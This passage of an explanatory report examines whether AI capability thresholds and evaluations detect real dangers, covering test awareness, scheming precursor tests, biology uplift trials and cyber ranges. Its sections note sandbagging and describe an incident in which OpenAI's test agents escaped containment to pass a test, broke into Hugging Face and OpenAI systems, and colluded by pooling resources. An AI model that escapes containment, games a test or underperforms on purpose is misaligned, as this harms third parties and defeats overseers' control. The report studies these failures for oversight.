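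Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The method also assumes that the models answered honestly. The study did not measure whether models act on what they notice. A model that recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, would cause a miss, while one that used that knowledge to score higher could cause a false alarm.

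Test awareness has already left evaluators with less usable evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI also lists test awareness as a limitation of its alignment tests. Both cases concern how a model tends to behave, and neither shows that a model has hidden a dangerous skill. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

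### A back-test of precursor tests

Evaluators who want earlier warning can test for component skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous capability. Once they have direct tests of the capability, they can check whether these precursor tests gave any warning. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports such a check for scheming, in which a model deceives or subverts its developers or users to pursue a goal that conflicts with theirs.

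By May 2024 Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, had built tests of two skills it thought scheming would require. The first was reasoning about oneself. In a typical task, a model had to write an email containing a particular word, notice that a filter was blocking its output, and remove the word from the filter's list. The second was keeping track of what someone else knows. A model might have to order supplies for a gender-reveal party without letting the parent find out the baby's sex early. Apollo used these tests for its assessment of GPT-4o in OpenAI's system card, so they had already provided public evidence about a real model.

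Apollo published direct tests of scheming that December. For the back-test, it ran 22 models on every precursor and scheming test, 100 times each, and recorded how often they succeeded. Each test came in easy, medium and hard versions, and the harder versions gave fewer hints.

Apollo then looked for pairs of thresholds that would have worked as an early warning. At each level of difficulty, it combined ten possible thresholds on the precursor tests with ten on the scheming tests, giving 100 pairs. A good pair would have few misses, which are models that scored above the scheming threshold but did not reach the precursor threshold. Some pairs had low miss rates, but many of these results were almost trivial, for example because they concerned only scheming scores above 0.85. Misses were common when the precursor threshold was as high as the scheming threshold or higher. Apollo also counted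 false alarms, which it considered less serious, and judged the overall rates "unacceptably bad for high-risk cases".

Even the better pairs may make the tests look more useful than they are. With only 22 models and 100 pairs to choose from at each level, some pairs would do well by chance, and nobody could have known in 2024 which ones to pick.

Predicting a model's scheming score directly from its precursor score also worked poorly. The easy precursor tests helped somewhat, but the hard ones either didn't help or were misleading. Apollo's explanation is that the hard tests often depended on a single odd insight. Without a hint, even a very capable model rarely thinks to check whether something is altering its output, so it scores zero. A company would be wrong to find such a zero reassuring, because it results from a quirk of the test.

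The precursor scores correlated strongly with general ability (0.82), but the scheming scores correlated more weakly (0.41, not statistically significant). Apollo suspects that its scheming tests measured a model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability. If so, the precursors failed to predict the scheming scores partly because of how the scheming tests were designed.

Apollo presents the work as a research note, less rigorous than its published papers, and asks readers not to draw broad conclusions from it. Apollo thinks both sets of tests could be much better and that other precursor tests may not share their faults. The back-test also compares one set of tests with another, so it cannot show how well either predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. Still, a specialist evaluator had used these tests on a leading model, and Apollo now recommends testing for the dangerous capability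 itself wherever possible.

### A forecast with controls for false alarms

Precursors can work very well as warnings when researchers understand how an ability forms. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to recognise a sequence from earlier in a text and continue it in the same way. This ability appears abruptly during the training of small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Its precursor, a component that attends to the immediately preceding token, forms shortly before it.

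Howe trained 30 small models with the same settings but different random seeds. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The timing of the precursor predicted the order in which they acquired it almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training. A rule based on the ordinary training loss, a measure of prediction error, ranked the models equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice, so it detected the ability at about the time it appeared.

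To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could never acquire induction. Ten learned from text with no repetition, and five had too few layers. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on two new set-ups. The predicted interval contained the true moment in all ten runs of the first and nine of the ten runs of the second.

Howe then tried to break the rule by designing an artificial language in which the precursor is useful for its own sake, so that a model would develop it whether or not induction could follow. The alarm went off for all ten models that could not acquire induction. Requiring a second signal from the model's behaviour at the same checkpoint removed all ten false alarms and still gave a median notice of 1,900 steps. However, ten runs are a small sample, and a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 25% would produce no false alarms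 in ten runs about one time in 18.

The delay between alarm and ability also turned out not to be fixed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, more than doubled the delay. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional rule, in which the alarm comes about 84% of the way to the ability. This rule held in five more runs at a new setting.

Howe, the paper's only author, studied one ability in small models and recorded the predictions in a public code repository instead of with an independent registry. The paper lists "frontier applicability" as not established. Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor inside the network. Leading developers also train each large model only once, so they have no set of near-identical runs from which to learn the usual delay. They change their training methods between models too, which could change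 the delay.

The developer also lacks models known to be incapable, and without them it cannot tell how often its tests raise false alarms. Howe thinks this gap would be the most practical to close. A company could in principle train versions of a model without the material that a capability depends on, run its usual tests on them and count the alarms to estimate f.

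## Biology: whether the announced crossings marked a real capability

Biology gives outsiders their best chance of checking whether an announced crossing was a false alarm. As a precaution, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its biology threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July. That summer Active Site, a research nonprofit, had novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with Opus 4 and other leading models and some with only the internet. In a similar comparison by another team, models helped novices a great deal with computer-based tasks, but any benefit in Active Site's laboratory was too small for the trial to confirm.

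### What the models knew

Much of the early evidence came from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the respondent has to identify every correct one. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions from each expert's own field.

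Scores have risen since then. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a 2026 Hindustan Times news feature, reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. It also says such results influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a newer model, Beam, among the highest scorers, but only on the questions that need no images. Experts scored 21.1% on that subset, and scores on the subset are not directly comparable with scores on the whole test.

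The VCT measures practical knowledge and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score is good evidence that a model can advise someone who describes a problem clearly, but much weaker evidence that a novice would notice the problem, describe it correctly and carry out the advice.

### What novices could do at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use the models' knowledge ("in silico" means done on a computer). Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one longer task each, either with models or with only the internet. Those with models could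 consult several, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Opus 4.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and the percentage itself was about three and a half times as high. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, experts still scored higher than novices who had models.

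The comparison between novices and experts is inexact because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time. The written results also come from just ten people, all of whom knew when they were using a model. Still, the gap between working with and without models was large on most tests.

The models showed no benefit on one long virology task, where novices averaged 53.4% with them and 58.2% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models had less to contribute because they had given everyone the published paper the task was based on. The task had other problems, including a section of the instructions that the researchers accidentally left out. But if their explanation is right, the models helped mainly by finding specialist information and would add less for someone who already had it.

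Models working alone often beat novices who were using models, so many participants were not eliciting the best answers the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, but this is weak evidence about the protections Anthropic introduced with Opus 4, because only 11% of participants used that model.

### What novices could do in a laboratory

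*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, the largest public test of whether language models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

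The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or gave them protocols.

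The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was completing all three core tasks. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's association, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

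Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself (core) | 18% | 12% |
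| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest benefit was in growing cells. The difference of 14 percentage points fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Participants with models also finished this task about six days earlier. Because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in several ways, one positive result is only modest evidence.

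Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a modest hindrance or a considerable help, but an average benefit much above two and a half times is unlikely. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

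Novices with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. This suggests that the models helped people start and make progress, but the steps within a task depend on one another, so the 21 results are not independent.

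### Why the results differ

The computer study used well-defined questions, while novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask and whether the answer made sense. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in tests such as the VCT, in technical language that a beginner would not know. An expert can also spot a poor answer and ask for a better one. This may explain why models appear to help trained scientists more than they helped the novices in the trial.

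Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. About 40% of the group with models never showed a model an image. Yet the people who used models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

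The trial was also scored differently from a written test. A novice who failed any core task failed the main measure, whereas a wrong answer on a written test doesn't affect the next question. A model can therefore help at many points without changing the number of people who finish.

The models' mistakes are also part of the explanation. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined how much this mattered in the DNA task. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose suitable materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

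The original analysis recorded 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which seemed to point to poor hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 41% of them succeeded, about double the 21% that the original count implies.

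Poor advice therefore accounts for some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. But the 41% figure probably overstates what the others could have done, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written requests better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their evidence on the newer models concerns the quality of advice, so it does not show that more novices would succeed.

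Researchers also disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people who cite tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down, group together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have.

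The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five people in either group managed each of the other two core tasks, even with eight weeks and a fully stocked laboratory. A novice who can learn each basic skill quickly may still be unable to combine them soon without help.

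Automation could change what a novice needs to learn. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, and Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could use such a system to do anything dangerous.

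### Whether the companies' tests are too easy

Critics say that the companies' biology tests have become too easy for current models. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the Active Site trial, agrees in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Companies could once argue that a model was safe because it did worse than experts on biology tests. They can no longer argue this from most of the tests, because models now beat experts on them, but the trial suggests that a high score does not establish that a model is dangerous.

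The criticism that the test is saturated is partly right. Models scoring around 60% on the VCT have not reached its ceiling, so it can still show whether one model knows more than another. But comparing models with individual experts is no longer informative, and that comparison gave the scores a meaning that people outside the field could understand. A rise from 55% to 61% does not show how many more novices could make a virus.

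One argument for written tests is their speed. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and developers released four new frontier models while the participants were working.

Cost is a weaker defence of written tests. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Researchers can reuse a written test on new models at little expense, but Righetti argues that this advantage shrinks when models beat most tests within months. He proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what the quick tests' results mean, while developers still run the quick tests on every model. The plan assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards after release, which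 it cannot do with an open-weight model.

Companies have also tested models with more than written questions. In longer trials described by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic gave novices Claude 3.7 or Claude 4 and asked them to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The uplift in these trials contributed to the stricter safeguards for Opus 4, so the designation did not depend only on quiz scores. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. A written plan can also look convincing and still fail in practice.

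Anthropic later ran a similar planning trial with doctoral-level biologists for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. Biologists with a model earned an average of 64% of the marks, compared with 37% for those without, but no plan was fully viable. This kind of test is harder than the VCT and more relevant to skilled attackers, but it cannot show what happens when someone tries to carry out the plan.

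The criticism therefore weakens some conclusions more than others. Failing an easy test despite good elicitation is still good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. If the model passes, the company needs results from a harder test to tell whether the model has the capability. If the company makes precautionary designations before then, easier tests will lead to more false alarms.

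### False alarms, precaution or an open question

The trial is the best evidence for calling the 2025 crossings false alarms. Participants could use Opus 4 without its filters, and many resembled the people Anthropic's threshold describes, who have basic technical backgrounds. They completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. The evidence against OpenAI's designation is less direct, because participants had o3 and, from August, GPT-5, but not ChatGPT agent.

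A trial that finds no significant effect should lower a reader's estimate of the probability that the capability is real, by an amount that depends on what the trial could have detected. Suppose a model with the capability would triple the odds that a novice completes the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A reader who started at 50% would then use Bayes' theorem to lower that estimate to about 22%, assuming a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect.

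If doubling the odds were enough to count as a real capability, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, and the same reader should lower their estimate only to about 40%. The result is slightly stronger evidence than these figures suggest, because the group with models did a little worse than the group without them, but it is still far from proving that the crossings were false alarms.

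Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, and most outside forecasters had expected them too. The study was large for a laboratory trial but too small for tasks this difficult. There were only nine completions among 153 people, so one or two more in either group would have changed the comparison noticeably.

The tasks were also narrower than the threshold. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and used a virus that is generally easier to make than influenza. These choices probably made success more common in both groups than it would be for someone working alone on a real pathogen. But the trial could have either overstated or understated uplift, because a model might help a great deal or very little with the parts of the work the trial left out.

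Other features of the trial may have led it to underestimate the benefit. Participants worked alone, could use the models only during sessions, and had little practice using them well. A determined attacker might prepare for longer or recruit a partner with laboratory experience. The trial measured the average benefit to ordinary volunteers, but a threshold meant to prevent rare disasters may depend more on what an unusually capable or persistent person could do.

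The precautions may still have been right, even though a trial months later had a disappointing result. In May 2025 Anthropic knew that models were beating experts on written tests and that small trials had found some uplift, and nobody had yet run a large laboratory trial. Righetti also argues in his post for METR that companies should build safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them.

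On balance, the designations were justified as decisions about safeguards, and it remains open whether the models had the capability in mid-2025. A very large benefit to the average novice is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible and might still satisfy the wording of the thresholds.

This verdict does not apply to the models of 2026. In November of that year, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. Anthropic's more recent CB-1 designations rest on stronger evidence of the models' knowledge, but they still lack a comparable public test of what novices can do with those models in a laboratory.

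### What result would settle it

Another trial could settle the matter only if companies first said how much uplift would cross their thresholds, which are worded as "significant" or "meaningful" help, with no figure given. Righetti mentions a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. On the core tasks, this would mean that roughly 22% of novices succeeded with models, compared with 7% without. Suppose companies and independent biologists agreed on such a figure beforehand. If the result's whole margin of error were above that figure, the trial would show that the capability was present. If it were entirely below, the trial would indicate a false alarm for the kind of user and work it covered.

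The new trial would need more participants or a design in which more of them succeed. At the success rates Active Site observed, it would need about 325 people in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Giving participants more time could reduce that number by raising the success rate. Participants would also need more practice with the models, so that a poor result couldn't be explained simply by their not knowing how to use them well, and they would have to do the work as one continuous project.

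To judge both the 2025 crossings and the current ones, researchers would need to compare three groups: people using only the internet, people using Opus 4 and other models from mid-2025, and people using the latest models. If only the latest models helped, the 2025 designations would have been early. If Opus 4 also helped a lot once people knew how to use it, the original trial would have missed a real capability. This comparison is possible only while developers keep the older models available to researchers.

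In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial were to find a fivefold uplift. Active Site has committed to repeating and refining its method, and suggests extending it to more experienced people, such as doctoral students. Testing thresholds such as CB-2 would require a trial with skilled teams, which Righetti expects to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is to make something new.

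## Cybersecurity: whether the announced crossings marked a real capability

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a few weeks after saying it could not rule this out. This is OpenAI's most serious crossing, and it is easier to check than any in biology because a test of hacking ability can come very close to the real act. Testers can install a copy of a widely used browser, ask a model to break into it and see within a day or two whether it succeeded, whereas researchers in biology have to stop well short of making a weapon.

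OpenAI said it believed that Astra met the definition of Critical, so the designation was not precautionary. Its summary of the finding matches the first of the two ways to qualify as Critical, which is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems (those with extra protection against attack) without human help. The evidence therefore has to show that the flaws were previously unknown, that the targets were hardened and numerous, and that the model had no human help.

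### The evidence for Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated tests and several supervised attempts to break into real software. Most of the automated tests compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship model.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result | What OpenAI changed or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser | Astra scored 100% | Revised scoring, which raises scores slightly |
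| ExploitBench, internal port | Do the same with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff | Astra took control of the program much more often than Sol | A new test that OpenAI built |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | Astra did better than Sol | A version that stays offline throughout |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without seeing their source code | Astra solved 99.2%, Sol 68.7%, with four attempts each | New to OpenAI's tests |
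| Sandbox Bench | Attack software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, in 22 challenges | Astra solved 10, Sol one | A new test that OpenAI built |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks, because the flaws were public and Astra may have learned about them in training. OpenAI thinks this may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI built the internal port to deal with this problem. Astra still did far better than Sol on the port's newer flaws, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

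OpenAI also retired the tests it had used for the High level, because its models had become too good at them. It changed the grading of another public test, SEC-bench Pro, after finding that the original grader could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited. Both changes are sensible, but they make Astra's scores harder to compare with those in earlier system cards.

OpenAI names a pass mark, which it calls an "indicative threshold", for each of its biology tests but for none of the cyber tests. Readers can see that Astra is much better than Sol at cybersecurity, but they cannot tell what score would have kept Astra at High.

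The supervised attempts are the best evidence for the designation. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and gave it the source code and standard research tools. The experts could step in for safety and check the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra could search the web and delegate tasks to up to 64 copies of itself.

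After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer itself. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra needed no more than 12 hours to find a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

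These results meet most of the definition. The flaws were new, the final targets were hardened and nobody guided the model. But the definition also requires "many" such systems, and OpenAI describes complete attacks on only two.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive hacking ability, provides some outside evidence. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for Sol. The success rate was 63% for Astra and 14% for Sol on the easy challenges, 30% and 15% on the medium ones, and 39% and 17% on the hard ones. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device, among other products.

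However, neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser attack in Irregular's testing worked only because one of the browser's main protections had been switched off. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a complete attack on the official release of a browser.

The two teams may have tested under different conditions. OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web and dozens of helpers for more than a day, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. They may also have used "hardened" in different senses. Seven failures are also weak evidence that Astra lacks the capability. If a model had an independent one-in-three chance of solving each of the hardest challenges, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

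Other outsiders can check only parts of the evidence. The makers of the affected software can confirm that a flaw is real once OpenAI or Irregular reports it, but not that the model found it without help. OpenAI has withheld the product names because users may not yet have installed the fixes. It also limits Astra's strongest cyber abilities to selected testers, so most researchers with an ordinary account could not repeat the work even on the public tests.

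There is good evidence that Astra is far more capable than Sol, and some of it comes from outside OpenAI. Whether Astra meets the full wording of the Critical threshold depends mainly on two attacks that only OpenAI has described. The designation probably marked a real capability, and it is better supported than any of the biology crossings, but nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that Astra meets the part of the threshold about many hardened systems.

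### What a simulated attack can show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies on the same simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. A model has to complete 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautions that this is not clear evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got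 stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before them.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported two completions.

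Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, a gap as large as three against six would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement was real. By July, both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were consistently taking over the simulated company network, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

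AISI's ranges are easier than a defended target in several ways:

- The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in first.
- The experts who build a range put vulnerabilities in it and arrange them so that a complete route exists. In a real network there may be no such route, or an attacker may waste days looking for it.
- Nobody is defending the network. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder, cut off access and change passwords during the attack.
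- The ranges lack common defensive software, and a model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. It can try one noisy method after another until something works.

The ranges therefore test stealth less than any other ability, and stealth may also be improving more slowly than the others. On Irregular's separate tests of evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, even though Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws.

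AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. This doesn't show that the model reached even OpenAI's High level by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities, which the ranges don't directly test.

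Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so there was no company rating of Mythos Preview to check. The range results were still useful to the public because AISI had run the same test on both companies' models. AISI expects ranges without defences to become too easy to tell the best models apart. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is already building harder ranges with active defences.

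### The models behind the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with ExploitGym in an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models were looking for a way to pass the test when they got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face.

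Hugging Face discovered the attack independently. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model was involved (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. Hugging Face's account therefore supports the claim that AI agents ran the attack, and it predates any explanation from OpenAI.

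On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the models that took part in the attack as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the prototype was responsible for most of the attack and was similar in scale to Sol. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

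OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also describes a third model. On 19 July, in a separate test, an unreleased relative of Astra used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain control of some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says this model had different post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour) and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

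| Model | Part in the July events | Cyber rating at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research prototype | Carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face | None given in OpenAI's accounts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Repeated part of the attack and copied some private test data | High |
| Unreleased relative of Astra | Regained control of some of OpenAI's own systems | None given in OpenAI's accounts |
| Astra | None, according to OpenAI | None announced until August |

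OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and wrote there that it was "treating" Sol as High. In its notice of 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed Sol and other previous models at High and not Critical, but it didn't say whether those models included the prototype. OpenAI can't have designated the prototype as Critical, because it later called Astra the first model at that level.

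OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved is consistent with this record, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no similar model was involved. A model closely related to Astra attacked OpenAI's own systems, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face has no public rating.

### A miss, a high threshold or a failure of containment

The breach is consistent with Sol's rating. Sol's agents copied an attack that another model had developed, and Hugging Face's systems blocked some of their attempts to go further. The breach was serious, but roughly what a reader of the High definition should have expected from Sol with its safeguards reduced.

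Public test results supported the same expectation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argued the day after OpenAI's announcement that the models' ability to carry out such an attack was not surprising. Several independent tests had already found that leading models could discover unknown flaws and combine them to break into realistic systems. Epoch AI argued with hindsight and did not claim that anyone could have predicted the details, but the results it cited predated the breach.

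The case for calling the prototype a miss is stronger. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents found new flaws, acted without human direction and could "successfully attack hardened production environments". A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The agents' only instruction was to solve the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the prototype may have met that condition weeks before OpenAI suspected that Astra had.

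The targets, however, may not have been hardened in the threshold's sense. The agents got in partly through other people's security lapses and partly through flaws they discovered themselves, and breaking into one company's platform doesn't establish that they could break into a bank or a power grid. OpenAI also has a reason to describe the targets as hardened, since that makes its failure to contain the agents look less avoidable.

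The other complication is that many agents took part. They were supposed to work separately but found a way to share discoveries and pool their computing power, and OpenAI thinks this made them far more capable than any one agent. A rating based on a single agent would not have reflected this. But real attackers can run many agents too, so if cooperation makes a model more dangerous, a good test should include it. OpenAI let Astra use dozens of helpers in its later tests.

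The prototype's results on the tests OpenAI later used for Astra could settle whether the prototype was at the Critical level. In July the company said it would take the case to its Safety Advisory Group after the investigation. Its account of 26 August describes many new safeguards but gives no rating. Until OpenAI publishes a rating, the prototype is best described as a possible miss at Critical.

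The public had no warning about this model. OpenAI has committed to disclosures about models it releases, and it never intended to release this prototype. The breach happened during internal testing, and OpenAI's framework does not require the company to announce the results of such testing.

Whether the Critical threshold is too high depends partly on what protections a lower rating requires. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical. Before the breach, OpenAI tested models below Critical with their usual safeguards turned off and without the system that monitors their reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This made sense for measuring what the models could do, but it meant that one of them could break out of a test and attack a real company before anyone intervened.

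OpenAI has since applied some protections below the Critical level. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during evaluation or reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful actions. This suggests that OpenAI concluded it should not wait for a model to reach Critical before monitoring internal tests. The definition of Critical could still be a reasonable description of an extreme ability, but OpenAI was wrong to delay so much of its internal protection until a model met it.

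The containment failure explains more of what happened than the rating does. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June staff investigated another alert and decided they did not need to stop the test. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, also treats the breach as a warning about developers' ability to control and contain capable systems.

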